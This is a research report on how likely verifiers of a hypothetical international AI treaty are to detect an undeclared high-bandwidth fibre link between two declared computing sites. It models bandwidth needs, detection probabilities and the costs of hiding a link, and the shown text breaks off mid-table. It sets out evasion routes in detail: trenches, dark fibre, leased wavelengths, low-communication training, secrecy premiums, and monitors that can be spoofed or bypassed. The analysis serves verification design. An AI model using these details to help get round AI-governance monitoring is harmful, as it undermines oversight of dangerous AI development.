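# Estimating the chance of detecting an undeclared high-bandwidth link between AI computing sites

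## Hidden links between AI sites and what a detection probability means

An inter-site link is a data connection that lets two separate computing sites work on the same AI training run, the weeks or months of computation in which a large model learns from data. Developers prefer to keep a run in one building or on one campus because it uses thousands of specialised chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would restrain dangerous AI development by limiting this hardware. If such an agreement capped the size of each site, a government that wanted more computing power could build two sites below the cap, declare both accurately, and join them with optical fibre that it did not disclose. The fibre would be an undeclared link if the agreement required parties to report such connections.

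Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how likely a verifier is to notice an undeclared high-bandwidth link between AI computing sites. An analyst has to first define what event the probability refers to, then build an estimate from probability theory, the engineering of fibre networks and precedents such as nuclear safeguards.

### Why a cap on sites invites hidden links

Without a ban on large training runs, developers will mostly do them in a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a ban gives anyone who still wants a large run a reason to spread it over sites of, say, 5,000 chips each. They conclude that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, and that tracking chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Harack, Trager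 and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, plan for the same danger by assuming that training across distant sites loses very little efficiency. This is one of their four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and how far it holds depends on how much bandwidth a violator can hide.

A secret fibre between two declared sites fits a little oddly into the existing schemes. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking what parties declare from checking that they have left nothing out. Parties can leave things out by doing undeclared work in known data centres or by keeping hidden clusters, which may include large collections of chips scattered over many places. With a secret fibre between declared sites, the violator hides a use of known chips rather than the chips themselves.

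For all these tasks, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each meant to be sufficient on its own: security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables between chips, sensors that measure properties such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If the chip features or the taps worked as intended, a hidden link would matter much less, because the joint training run would show up in the chips' records or traffic whatever path the data took between sites. But they expect that violators could get round the chip features and the attached devices until research advances substantially, and they call the effectiveness of the three personnel layers unclear. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. They say satellites and spies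 can reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but not reliably what the machines compute, so for now verification depends heavily on detecting the link itself.

The most direct rule against links is a limit on bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to the outside, which can carry the text that users send and receive but not the updates that chips exchange during training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which restrict bandwidth or latency in some way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in total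 can pass between their host machines, or if someone has networked them to work together. A cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips) would have to be in a monitored facility.

All such rules depend on the verifier knowing about every cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the traffic in and out of a declared cluster, but a fibre that leaves through another wall bypasses the recording device. Schemes that attach tamper-resistant checking devices to chips have a similar gap, because they reveal nothing about data centres that lack the devices, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges.

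Researchers have mostly designed their search methods to find chips and buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of methods for finding hidden capacity includes satellite and aerial surveillance, power monitoring, signals intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews, but not checks of fibre routes or telecommunications companies' records. They estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, which differ from other buildings mainly in their visible cooling equipment. A buried cable has no such equipment and draws almost no power.

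### No agreement limits such links yet

The question is hypothetical for now, since news reports up to 28 November 2026 mention no agreement, between states or between companies, that limits links between AI sites. According to the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. The two countries' planned channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operating in mid-November, according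 to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

An American export rule comes nearest to counting joined sites together. The US Commerce Department issued it on 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, relaying TechCrunch, put the expected threshold at data centres "or networks" with the processing power of roughly 750 H100s. But this is one country's licensing rule, not a mutual limit that a verifier checks. The voluntary accord between the White House and American AI companies deals with auditors and internal controls, and Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists its deadlines at the end of December and January. The Antalya pledge, which Discover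 Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) describes, is also voluntary. It concerns energy and the environment, and neither the United States nor China has signed it.

### From one site to the other

A hypothetical example makes the hardware easier to follow. Two declared sites, A and B, are 120 km apart. This distance and all the example's other inputs are illustrative.

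Inside site A, network switches collect traffic from the servers and pass it to a room of long-distance equipment, where transceivers turn the electrical signals into light. Each transceiver uses its own wavelength, or colour, of light to carry a separate data channel, and a passive optical device merges many wavelengths onto a single fibre. The fibre leaves the building through an entry vault and runs into a conduit, a buried pipe that crews pull cables through. Large sites often have two entry vaults on different sides, so that a single digging accident cannot cut both routes. Conduits tend to follow roads, railways and pipelines, with access chambers along the way. A single cable may hold dozens or hundreds of fibres, and a link normally uses a pair of them, one for each direction.

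Good optical fibre loses about 0.2 decibels of signal per kilometre. Over the 120 km between A and B, the loss is 24 decibels, so roughly one part in 250 of the light arrives, before counting losses at joints and connectors. To compensate for such losses, operators typically place optical amplifiers every 80 to 100 km. A common industry standard for plug-in transceivers, 400ZR, covers single spans of up to 120 km with amplifiers only at the ends, so a perfectly straight cable might just work without an amplifier in the middle. But real cables follow bends in the road, so a real route would probably need an amplifier hut with its own power supply outside both sites' fences, where somebody might find it.

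The violator does not have to own any of this. It can lease a wavelength from a carrier, a telecommunications company that transports data for others. The signal then runs from site A to the carrier's nearest node, perhaps through an exchange building where several carriers hand traffic to one another, and on to site B among the wavelengths of ordinary customers. The violator can also use dark fibre, which is installed fibre that carries no traffic until its user attaches equipment. The concealment route determines how much of the link the violator has to add.

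| Part of the link | New trench | Existing conduit or dark fibre | Leased carrier capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site entry | Usually new | New or already there | Usually already there |
| Conduit | New | Already there | Carrier's |
| Fibre pair | New | New cable in old conduit, or an idle pair | Carrier's |
| Long-distance transceivers | Violator's | Violator's | Usually carrier's |
| Amplifiers | Violator's | Violator's, sometimes in rented space | Carrier's |
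| Carrier exchange | None | Sometimes | Often |

One wavelength commonly carries 400 Gbit/s, and a fibre pair can carry several dozen wavelengths. A single leased wavelength would therefore carry 16 times the 25 Gbit/s in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, though that might or might not be enough to train a model worth hiding.

How much a verifier can watch depends heavily on whether the cable is laid at sea or on land. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied data centres on the seabed, each of which needs a cable to shore for power and data. They count around 60 cable-laying ships worldwide, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay power cable, and commercial cable layers carry transponders that broadcast their position. On land, an ordinary digging crew can dig the trench, and there is no short list of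 such crews to track.

### Three probabilities, one of them usually missing

Imagine now that an agreement covers 1,000 pairs of sites like A and B. Hidden links join 20 of the pairs and the other 980 have none. The verifier works by rules that define an alarm, a finding that somebody must follow up. Over one year these rules produce an alarm for 80 per cent of the linked pairs and for 5 per cent of the unlinked ones. (The 80 per cent is stipulated for the sake of the arithmetic. For A and B themselves an analyst would have to estimate it, route by route.)

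The verifier ends the year with 16 alarms for pairs of sites that have a link and 49 for pairs that don't. The alarm probability, the chance of an alarm if a link exists, is 80 per cent. The false alarm probability, the chance of an alarm if no link exists, is 5 per cent. The chance that an alarm is right is 16 in 65, or about 25 per cent, which is easily confused with the 80 per cent chance of detecting a link. An alarm here is about three times as likely to be wrong as right because pairs without links are so much more common.

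The chance that a link exists before anyone counts the evidence is the prior, in this case 2 per cent. The chance afterwards is the posterior. What moves one to the other is the likelihood ratio, which expresses how many times more probable the finding is if the link exists than if it does not: 80 divided by 5, or 16. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

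Multiplying odds of 1:49 by 16 gives 16:49, which is again a probability of 16 in 65. If the prior had been 20 per cent, say because the government had cheated before, the same alarm would have raised the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a posterior of 80 per cent. The higher posterior comes entirely from the higher prior, since the verifier's methods are the same.

The prior can also make a weak regime look strong, because a verifier can be highly confident without having searched for links. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent credence as a level that a verifier might find sufficient. In the example, the verifier can be 98 per cent confident that any given pair has no hidden link before collecting any evidence, even though there are 20 hidden links.

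A claim that a regime has "80 per cent detection" of hidden links means very little without the false alarm probability. A verifier who raises an alarm about every pair of sites detects every link but learns nothing, because the likelihood ratio is 1. If the detection probability is 80 per cent and the prior probability of a link is 2 per cent, the posterior probability after an alarm is about 3 per cent when the false alarm probability is 50 per cent, and about 77 per cent when it is 0.5 per cent.

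A detection probability depends just as much on the period it covers. If the 80 per cent covers five years and the chance of an alarm is the same every month, the chance of detection is about 28 per cent in any one year and about 8 per cent over a three-month training run. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as work that occupies thousands of chips for multiple months, so a violator might need the link for only a few months. A constant monthly chance is a simplification, and probably a poor one for a new trench. Teague and colleagues found that satellite imaging of seabed sites works best during construction and maintenance, and a trench on land must also be easiest to see while it is open.

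The chance of detection also depends on how the violator obtains the link. A verifier might catch nearly every new trench but hardly any leased wavelengths, and averaging the two would be misleading because the violator can choose between them. Baker and colleagues argue that, in verification generally, a rational violator picks the option least likely to be detected, so the overall detection probability is roughly the probability for that option. They add that high costs might push a violator towards a riskier option, and that several small violations of different kinds could add up to a large one. Both caveats apply to fibre, where someone could combine a few modest leases with a strand or two of dark fibre.

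The chance of detection also depends on the size of the link, because adding one wavelength to a busy carrier network leaves far less to find than laying a new cable with hundreds of fibres. "Detection" may mean either an alarm or a confirmed detection, which is an alarm that follow-up has turned into evidence good enough to act on. A claim precise enough to check might be, for example, that a link of at least a stated capacity between sites A and B, hidden in leased carrier capacity, has an 80 per cent chance of raising at least one alarm within twelve months of the first work on it. The claim would also state the false alarm rate, such as alarms on about 5 per cent of unlinked pairs a year.

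## Deciding how large a link must be caught

Before estimating the chance of finding a link, an analyst has to decide how much data the link must carry. Two sites might need a cable full of fibres to train a model together, or only a slightly busier internet connection, and a verifier would look for these in very different ways.

### From the size of the model to the size of the link

The simplest way to train one model at two sites is to keep a complete copy at each and give each site half of every batch of training data. After processing its half, a site has a gradient. This is a list with one number for each of the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts), indicating which way to move that parameter and how far. The sites then average their gradients, update both copies identically and start on the next batch. One such round is a step. Each site needs the other's whole gradient,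 so the link has to carry, in each direction,

rate = parameters × bits per gradient value ÷ time allowed for synchronisation

For A and B, we use illustrative figures of 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, 16 bits per gradient value and 10-second steps. The gradient is 16 terabits (Tbit), so sending it within 10 seconds takes 1.6 Tbit/s each way. Two wavelengths at 800 Gbit/s would carry that, or four at the more common 400 Gbit/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, do a similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Their assumptions of 16 bits and roughly 10-second steps give about 1.1 Tbit/s each way.

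The least certain input is the time allowed. Using all 10 seconds presumes that the sites send data while they go on computing and that the chips never have to wait. Compare the pair with site A working alone, which would need 20 seconds to process the whole batch. On a 0.8 Tbit/s link the exchange itself takes 20 seconds, so the pair is no faster than A alone and the violator has gained nothing. The same is true of a 1.6 Tbit/s link if the sites cannot overlap sending and computing at all, because each step then takes 10 seconds of one followed by 10 seconds of the other. For ordinary training of this model, 1.6 Tbit/s is therefore fairly close to the least that a violator would find worthwhile. (Gradient values of 8 bits would halve all these rates.)

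### Networks that developers have designed or built

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, considers a much larger case. Its hypothetical training run draws 10 gigawatts at 23 sites beside gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 km of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so its gradient at 16 bits per parameter is about 1,150 Tbit. Each step takes about five seconds, and Epoch AI allowed only 5 per cent of that for synchronisation, so that the run would take at most 5 per cent longer even if no sending overlapped with computing. This strict limit raises the required rate to 6,000 Tbit/s between neighbouring sites, or about 120 fibre pairs. An exchange then takes about 220 milliseconds, including 24 milliseconds for light to travel through the fibre.

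If the sites could spread the same gradient over the full five seconds, they would need only about 230 Tbit/s. Epoch AI's 5 per cent rule would leave A and B half a second per step and raise their requirement from 1.6 to 32 Tbit/s. That would take forty wavelengths at 800 Gbit/s, which still fit on one fibre pair if a pair carries 64, as Epoch AI assumes. A violator who wanted twenty times the bandwidth would therefore need much more equipment at each end, but not a wider trench or a second cable.

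Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. It still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the electricity, because a distributed run has more points of failure and is harder to engineer. The 23-site network exists only as a design, but Epoch AI also mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, more than eight times the distance between A and B.

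Meta has trained models across buildings at full scale, though over shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes training jobs on 100,000 chips in several buildings, which Meta has run since it trained Llama 4. Like A and B in the example, the buildings work on different data and exchange gradients. About 11.3 per cent of all network traffic crossed between buildings. Ninety-nine per cent of messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside one building. The software starts sending each layer's gradient as soon as that layer is finished, so most of the sending happens while the chips are still computing. This makes the 10-second allowance for A and B look reasonable, if slightly generous.

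Li and colleagues mostly give bandwidth as a ratio of what the machines could send to what the links between buildings can carry, which does not translate directly into a rate for A and B. Their results on distance are easier to apply. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so it takes about 600 microseconds to cover the 120 km from A to B. In a simulation of 100,000 chips, raising the delay on each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds lengthened a training step by 7 per cent, or by 30 per cent if the network also lost one packet in 5,000. Some other simulated set-ups slowed down far more, especially when the software split the gradient into many small messages. They also tested real hardware over spools of fibre up to 500 km long, and found that the largest exchanges needed manual tuning beyond 100 km. A competent violator could probably run a 120 km link with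 a modest loss of speed, but would need time to get it working well.

The two sites could also split the model by layers, with the first half at A and the second half at B. The link would then carry activations, the intermediate results passed from one layer to the next, and their gradients on the way back. On a tightly restricted connection, Li and colleagues got a 49.4 per cent speedup from this arrangement for a model with 128 "experts", groups of parameters, only a few of which are used for any given piece of text. But splitting by layers does not necessarily allow a smaller link, because the traffic grows with the amount of text in a batch. With illustrative values of 60 million tokens (word fragments) per batch and 16,000 activation values per token, about 15 Tbit would cross in each direction at every step, almost the same as the gradient.

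### Training with hardly any link

All these figures assume that the sites synchronise after every step, which may not be necessary. Each site can train its own copy for, say, 50 steps and then calculate how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange. The sites swap and average these changes, then continue training from the result. Each exchange is still 16 Tbit, but A and B now have 500 seconds for it, so 32 Gbit/s is enough.

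*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) traces this technique from a 2019 paper on local training steps through DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, to DiLoCo's successors. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends one part of the model at a time while the sites keep computing. A and B would need something like it to spread an exchange evenly over 500 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, keeps a run going when some hardware fails and allows a mix of chip types.

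Sites can also compress their updates by sending a rough version of each one and adding what they left out to the next. The developers of Covenant-72B, a model of about 72 billion parameters trained over the internet, compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, according to Rahman. Compression of 150-fold would reduce the bandwidth A and B need from 32 Gbit/s to about 0.2 Gbit/s.

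| How A and B synchronise | Rate each way | What could carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Every step, within half a second | 32 Tbit/s | 40 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s on one fibre pair |
| Every step, over the full 10 seconds | 1.6 Tbit/s | 2 wavelengths of 800 Gbit/s |
| Every 50 steps, over 500 seconds | 32 Gbit/s | A small part of one wavelength |
| Every 50 steps, with 150-fold compression | 0.2 Gbit/s | A good internet connection |

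The bottom row needs about 8,000 times less bandwidth than the 1.6 Tbit/s row. Whether a violator could really use it depends on how much worse the training gets. Rahman built a simulator to estimate this for a harder case than A and B, in which a developer scatters chips over many hidden clusters, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s and an internet connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s). The simulator multiplies the total computation by an efficiency between 0 and 1, which is itself a product:

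efficiency = synchronisation factor × compression factor × averaging factor × activation factor

The synchronisation factor accounts for the drift between copies while they train separately. It falls with the logarithm of the number of steps between exchanges, and for a model of 250 billion parameters it is about 0.91 at 50 steps. The compression factor is 0.99 by default. The averaging factor accounts for the possibility that many copies trained on different data may find different solutions, whose average can be worse than any of them. This is usually the largest loss, and the factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. The activation factor applies only if clusters split a model between them by layers.

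By this estimate, a developer would need two small clusters and $1.6 million of hardware to pass 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training), the level above which the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues bans training. Matching the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would take 101 clusters and $91 million. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 4,706 clusters and $3.8 billion. Small clusters have too little memory for a model of the right size, so they train a smaller one for too long. After a further correction for this, the GPT-4-sized run is equivalent to only about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of well-planned training in one place.

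Rahman also varied the bandwidth for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The cheapest hardware for the run costs $12.9 million at 1 Gbit/s, $30.7 million at 100 Mbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. Limiting bandwidth therefore raises the cost greatly only at speeds well below those of ordinary home broadband. The average American connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57 Mbit/s.

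Much of this is extrapolation. The main efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and the simulator applies them to models 10 to 300 times larger, with up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this type when Rahman wrote, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25. Rahman considers the finding that distributed training can cross the legal thresholds robust, but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

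A and B would avoid the worst of these losses, since they keep only two copies of the model and have plenty of memory. In the simulated run with two clusters, which synchronised a model of 91 billion parameters every 18 steps, efficiency was about 80 per cent. If efficiency were the same for a trillion parameters, A and B together would do the work of 1.6 separate sites over a connection of well under 1 Gbit/s. It might be lower, because a trillion parameters is about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, but a verifier would be unwise to rely on that.

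Low average traffic can still be conspicuous to someone monitoring the right cable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a small model with DiLoCo on four chips in two machines, synchronising every 500 steps. This cut traffic between the machines about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run because each synchronisation produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, whereas answering users' queries with a language model averaged around 10 kilobytes per second. However, the monitor was software on the machines, which the researchers call "trivially spoofable". It also covered only the channels they used, so an undeclared fibre would bypass it.

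### What the 25 Gbit/s criterion covers

The 25 Gbit/s test in the treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the American non-profit where Scher and colleagues work. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the drafters wanted a rule that ordinary people would never break by accident, so they chose a speed faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the networks that join AI chips.

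The criterion helps determine which chips a government must register and monitor. It does not cap the bandwidth between registered sites. Assuming A and B each hold far more than 16 H100s, both would be on the register with or without a link. But the draft also requires governments to list the connections of registered chips and update the list at least every 90 days, so leaving out the fibre between A and B would probably still be a violation.

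A link of 1.6 Tbit/s is 64 times the criterion of 25 Gbit/s, so it clearly meets it. A link of 32 Gbit/s is much closer to the criterion, and A and B could reduce it to 25 Gbit/s by synchronising every 64 steps instead of every 50. They might also stay under the criterion while synchronising at every step, since 150-fold compression would reduce 1.6 Tbit/s to about 11 Gbit/s. This is more speculative, because Covenant-72B used compression together with infrequent synchronisation.

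The draft can still cover slower links, because its separate test for chips networked to work together applies at any speed. An inspector can read a link's capacity off the equipment, but to prove that two sites are training together over a slow connection, the inspector has to find out what the traffic is for, which is harder. MIRI concedes a similar point about small hidden clusters, whose owner could deny that a cluster was part of anything larger.

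To fix this, MIRI added a memory limit, so that a cluster also counts if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. An evader would then have to run about five times as many clusters. MIRI writes that this nearly doubles the cost of evasion, while Rahman, who also works there, puts the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The change does not address the case of A and B, which are declared and already over both limits.

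### The link that an estimate should assume

In the worked example, the link to be caught carries 1.6 Tbit/s each way over the 120 km between A and B and operates for one year. This capacity is what the two sites can use with their installed transceivers, since an idle fibre pair could carry far more with additional equipment. At this rate, training across the two sites becomes worthwhile without the newer low-communication methods.

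The one-year operating period is a compromise between two estimates of the longest sensible training run. In a model that Rahman borrows from earlier work, that length depends on how quickly chips, software and budgets improve, because a run that starts later with better resources overtakes one that takes too long. The limit is about four and a half months at recent rates of progress, and would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress sharply. One year would cover three consecutive 100-day runs or a single long one. It does not include the time the violator spends building or leasing the link.

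Training that needs little bandwidth between sites may leave no high-bandwidth link to find. If A and B can train together at 0.2 Gbit/s, the data fits within the internet connections that both sites have anyway, and a search for trenches, extra wavelengths or long-distance transceivers will find nothing. Even a high probability of detecting the 1.6 Tbit/s link does not apply to that case. The verifier would have to rely on evidence of what the chips are computing, or on people who know about the joint training.

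## Pricing each way of hiding the link in money and time

A new trench between A and B would cost the violator roughly $4 million to $14 million. Leasing the same 1.6 Tbit/s from a carrier would probably cost less than $2 million in the first year. These estimates exclude any spending on secrecy. They are based mostly on prices in the United States and Europe, but a government digging at home would pay local wages.

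### A new trench

The Fiber Broadband Association's *2025 Fiber Deployment Cost Annual Report*, an American industry survey covering 38 states, has the most useful public figures on digging. The median cost of laying fibre underground in 2025 was $18 per foot, or about $59 per metre, so 120 km would cost $7.1 million. The median for hanging cable on poles was $8 per foot, or $3.1 million for the same distance. Poles are not always cheaper, though. Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber Industry Confronts Marathon of BEAD Compliance, Data Center Backlash* (2026) reports that a builder at an industry conference said the cost of rural builds had risen from $20,000–25,000 per mile to as much as $100,000, mainly because of stricter rules on what poles may carry. The top figure is about $19 per foot, slightly more than the median for burial.

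The price of burial depends mostly on the method and on labour, which accounts for 72 per cent of it. According to the Fiber Broadband Association, burying cable directly costs about 40 per cent less than putting it in new conduit. Taking 40 per cent off the median gives a rough lower figure of $35 per metre. The upper figure of $100 per metre is an assumption that allows for rock, rivers and towns. At these rates, digging 120 km costs between $4.2 million and $12 million. The conduit itself costs at most $0.2 million for the whole route, at the 45 to 50 cents per foot that one rural provider quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bottlenecks Slowing BEAD* (2026).

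The violator also needs cable and equipment. Epoch AI budgeted $6,700 per km for cable with about 120 fibre pairs, or $0.8 million over 120 km, but a link that needs only one pair could use a much thinner cable. Epoch AI estimated that amplifiers cost $500 to $1,000 per km, or $60,000 to $120,000 over the same distance. Each site needs a suitable network switch, which costs about $21,600. The link also needs four transceivers at 800 Gbit/s or eight at 400 Gbit/s, which would cost $20,000 to $160,000 in total at an illustrative $5,000 to $20,000 each. Excluding the cable, the equipment therefore costs about $0.1 million to $0.3 million, a small fraction of the cost of the trench.

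According to the same survey, a crew of three can bury about 1,000 feet a day and a crew of seven about 1,585 feet (POTs and PANs, *Rising Costs of Broadband Construction*, 2026). Since 120 km is about 394,000 feet, one three-person crew would need 394 working days. Four such crews would need 98, or a little under five months, and ten would need about 39. Adding crews shortens the job but involves more people, and there would still be 394 crew-days during which a passer-by or a camera could see the digging.

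Permits often take longer than the digging. In Broadband Breakfast's *Permitting Delays Remain Top Broadband Deployment Obstacle* (2026), a lawyer for the fibre company Conterra said that railways take 12 to 15 months on average just to respond to a request to cross their land. Railways had recently given another company permit costs of $70,000 and $110,000. North Carolina gives its municipalities 30 days to decide. The limit for US federal land is 270 days, according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog, though environmental reviews can take years. If permits take 1 to 15 months and four crews then dig for five months, the trench takes about 6 to 20 months.

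Commercial builders' schedules suggest that the upper end is realistic. *1,200-mile fiber corridor to connect 4 major Midwest cities* (Randall, 2026) describes a project announced in September 2026. The partners already held exclusive rights to the route but did not expect to start digging until spring 2027. However, that route is sixteen times as long as the one between A and B, and the violator here is a government, which can waive its own permits and order a railway to cooperate. Those powers could cut the delay to little more than the five months of digging, though local officials might then notice that a construction project has no paperwork.

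The number of outsiders can only be a guess. An outsider here is anyone beyond the group that ordered the link who learns at least one fact about it, suspicious or not. For a new trench, an illustrative count is 50 to 200 people: 20 to 40 diggers and supervisors, 15 to 60 officials and owners of nearby pipes and cables, 10 to 80 landowners and railway staff, and 5 to 20 people at suppliers.

### Conduit and fibre that already exist

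If a usable conduit already runs between the sites, the violator can pull a new cable through it and avoid nearly all the digging. At an illustrative price of $5 to $15 per metre, including the cable, 120 km would cost $0.6 million to $1.8 million.

Dark fibre avoids even that work. *European Bandwidth Market* (Parker, 2025), an analysis for the telecommunications data company TeleGeography, explains that dark fibre has no standard price because the price depends on competition along the route, geography, how much the customer buys and how well the customer negotiates. At an assumed $25 to $250 per month for each kilometre of fibre pair, the example's 120 km would cost $36,000 to $360,000 a year. The violator still has to buy and run the equipment. Parker counts the high initial outlay and the need for in-house experts among the main drawbacks of dark fibre.

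Existing fibre may stop short of the sites. Burying up to 5 km of new fibre at each end would cost the violator as much as $0.6 million more at the median price. Outsiders are also more likely to see this work than any other part of the project.

Hiding the link is cheapest if A and B already have a declared one, because the violator can add undeclared wavelengths to it. If the declared link uses only a few of the wavelengths its fibre pair can carry, it has plenty of room for more. The extra 1.6 Tbit/s requires transceivers and perhaps a switch at each site, which cost between $60,000 and $200,000 in all. The violator doesn't have to dig, and the owner of the fibre may never learn that its customer has raised the capacity. However, the verifier already knows where this link is and has a reason to inspect it, and an inspector checking the declared capacity will be in the same room as the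 undeclared equipment.

An illustrative estimate for dark fibre is 2 to 9 months and 10 to 30 outsiders, mostly the fibre owner's salespeople, engineers and technicians. A new cable in old conduit might take 3 to 12 months and involve 15 to 50 outsiders, because crews have to open the access chambers along the route. Extra capacity on a declared link might take 1 to 6 months, nearly all of it spent buying and testing equipment, and involve 2 to 10 outsiders.

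### Wavelengths from a carrier

TeleGeography also publishes wavelength prices. According to Parker, the median price of a 100 Gbit/s wavelength between Frankfurt and London was $1,150 per month in the third quarter of 2025. A 400 Gbit/s wavelength cost 2.7 times as much, or about $3,105. The 1.6 Tbit/s link needs four 400 Gbit/s wavelengths, which together cost $149,000 per year.

Frankfurt to London is much longer than A to B, but it is also one of Europe's most competitive routes, so a quiet regional route might well cost more. The example therefore uses the price of an Atlantic crossing as a cautious upper figure, since 120 km on land would probably not cost more. *Customers Are Consuming More Bandwidth Than Ever* (Boudreau, 2025) gives a price of $32,272 per month for 100 Gbit/s between Johannesburg and London, which is 5.9 times the price between London and New York. The Atlantic price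 is thus about $5,470 per month. *400G* (Schult, 2026) reports that 400 Gbit/s costs 3.8 times as much as 100 Gbit/s on the Atlantic route, so each wavelength would cost about $20,800 per month, and four would cost about $1 million per year.

It is safer to assume four 400 Gbit/s leases. Using 800 Gbit/s wavelengths would halve that number, but they are not yet a standard product everywhere. Lumen, one of the largest American carriers, advertises wavelengths of up to 400 Gbit/s in *Wavelength Solutions*.

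TeleGeography's prices exclude installation and local access, the connection from a customer's building to the carrier's network. These can cost more than the long-distance part. AT&T (2024) listed a 2.5 Gbit/s port at $7,500 per month on a one-year contract, more than twice the price of the 400 Gbit/s wavelength from Frankfurt to London. List prices for small, older services are a poor guide to what a large customer pays, and A and B probably already have fast carrier connections. The example therefore uses a range of $0 to $0.6 million for local access, the same as for dark fibre.

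Leasing can also be quick. Converge Digest reports that Lumen offers 100 and 400 Gbit/s wavelengths within 20 days on routes it has already prepared, whereas ordinary orders can take months. For illustration, a lease might take one to six months and involve 10 to 40 outsiders at the carrier and its contractors.

The larger the link, the better dark fibre compares with leasing. Carrel, in *Dark Fiber's 3 Barriers of Land Use, Engineering, and Sales*, points out that carriers charge more for more bandwidth, while the cost of dark fibre stays almost flat. He cites savings of 46 per cent on long routes at 400 Gbit/s, from research commissioned by Cisco. Cisco sells the equipment that dark fibre requires, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but dark fibre is surely cheaper in such cases. The 32 Tbit/s link for half-second exchanges would take 80 leased wavelengths, which would cost at least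 $3 million per year, and an order of that size would stand out at most carriers. On dark fibre, the violator would need 80 transceivers of 800 Gbit/s, at a one-off cost of $0.4 million to $1.6 million. For the 32 Gbit/s link, a single leased 100 Gbit/s wavelength is enough, and it costs $13,800 per year at the Frankfurt–London price.

### What secrecy adds

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what secrecy would add to the price of a link like this, so the figures below are illustrative assumptions. The violator employs 10 to 20 people to run the link and spends an extra $50,000 to $100,000 a year on each for vetting and higher pay. A cover company that signs contracts to keep the site's name off them costs $0.1 million to $0.5 million a year. Buying equipment slowly and through intermediaries doubles its price. Vetted construction crews cost twice as much as ordinary ones. Labour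 is 72 per cent of the cost of burial, so using these crews raises the price of the trench by 72 per cent. The example applies the same percentage increase to pulling cable through old conduit.

The table shows the cost of each option over the first year of operation, in millions of dollars. "Other items" means equipment and local access, except for the trench, where it means equipment, cable and one to five railway permits at $70,000 to $110,000 each.

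| Way of getting the link | Main item | Other items | Ordinary cost | Extra for secrecy | Months until it works | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trench | 120,000 m × $35–100 = 4.2–12.0 | 0.2–1.7 | 4.4–13.7 | 3.7–11.5 | 6–20 | 50–200 |
| New cable in existing conduit | 120,000 m × $5–15 = 0.6–1.8 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.7–2.7 | 1.2–4.1 | 3–12 | 15–50 |
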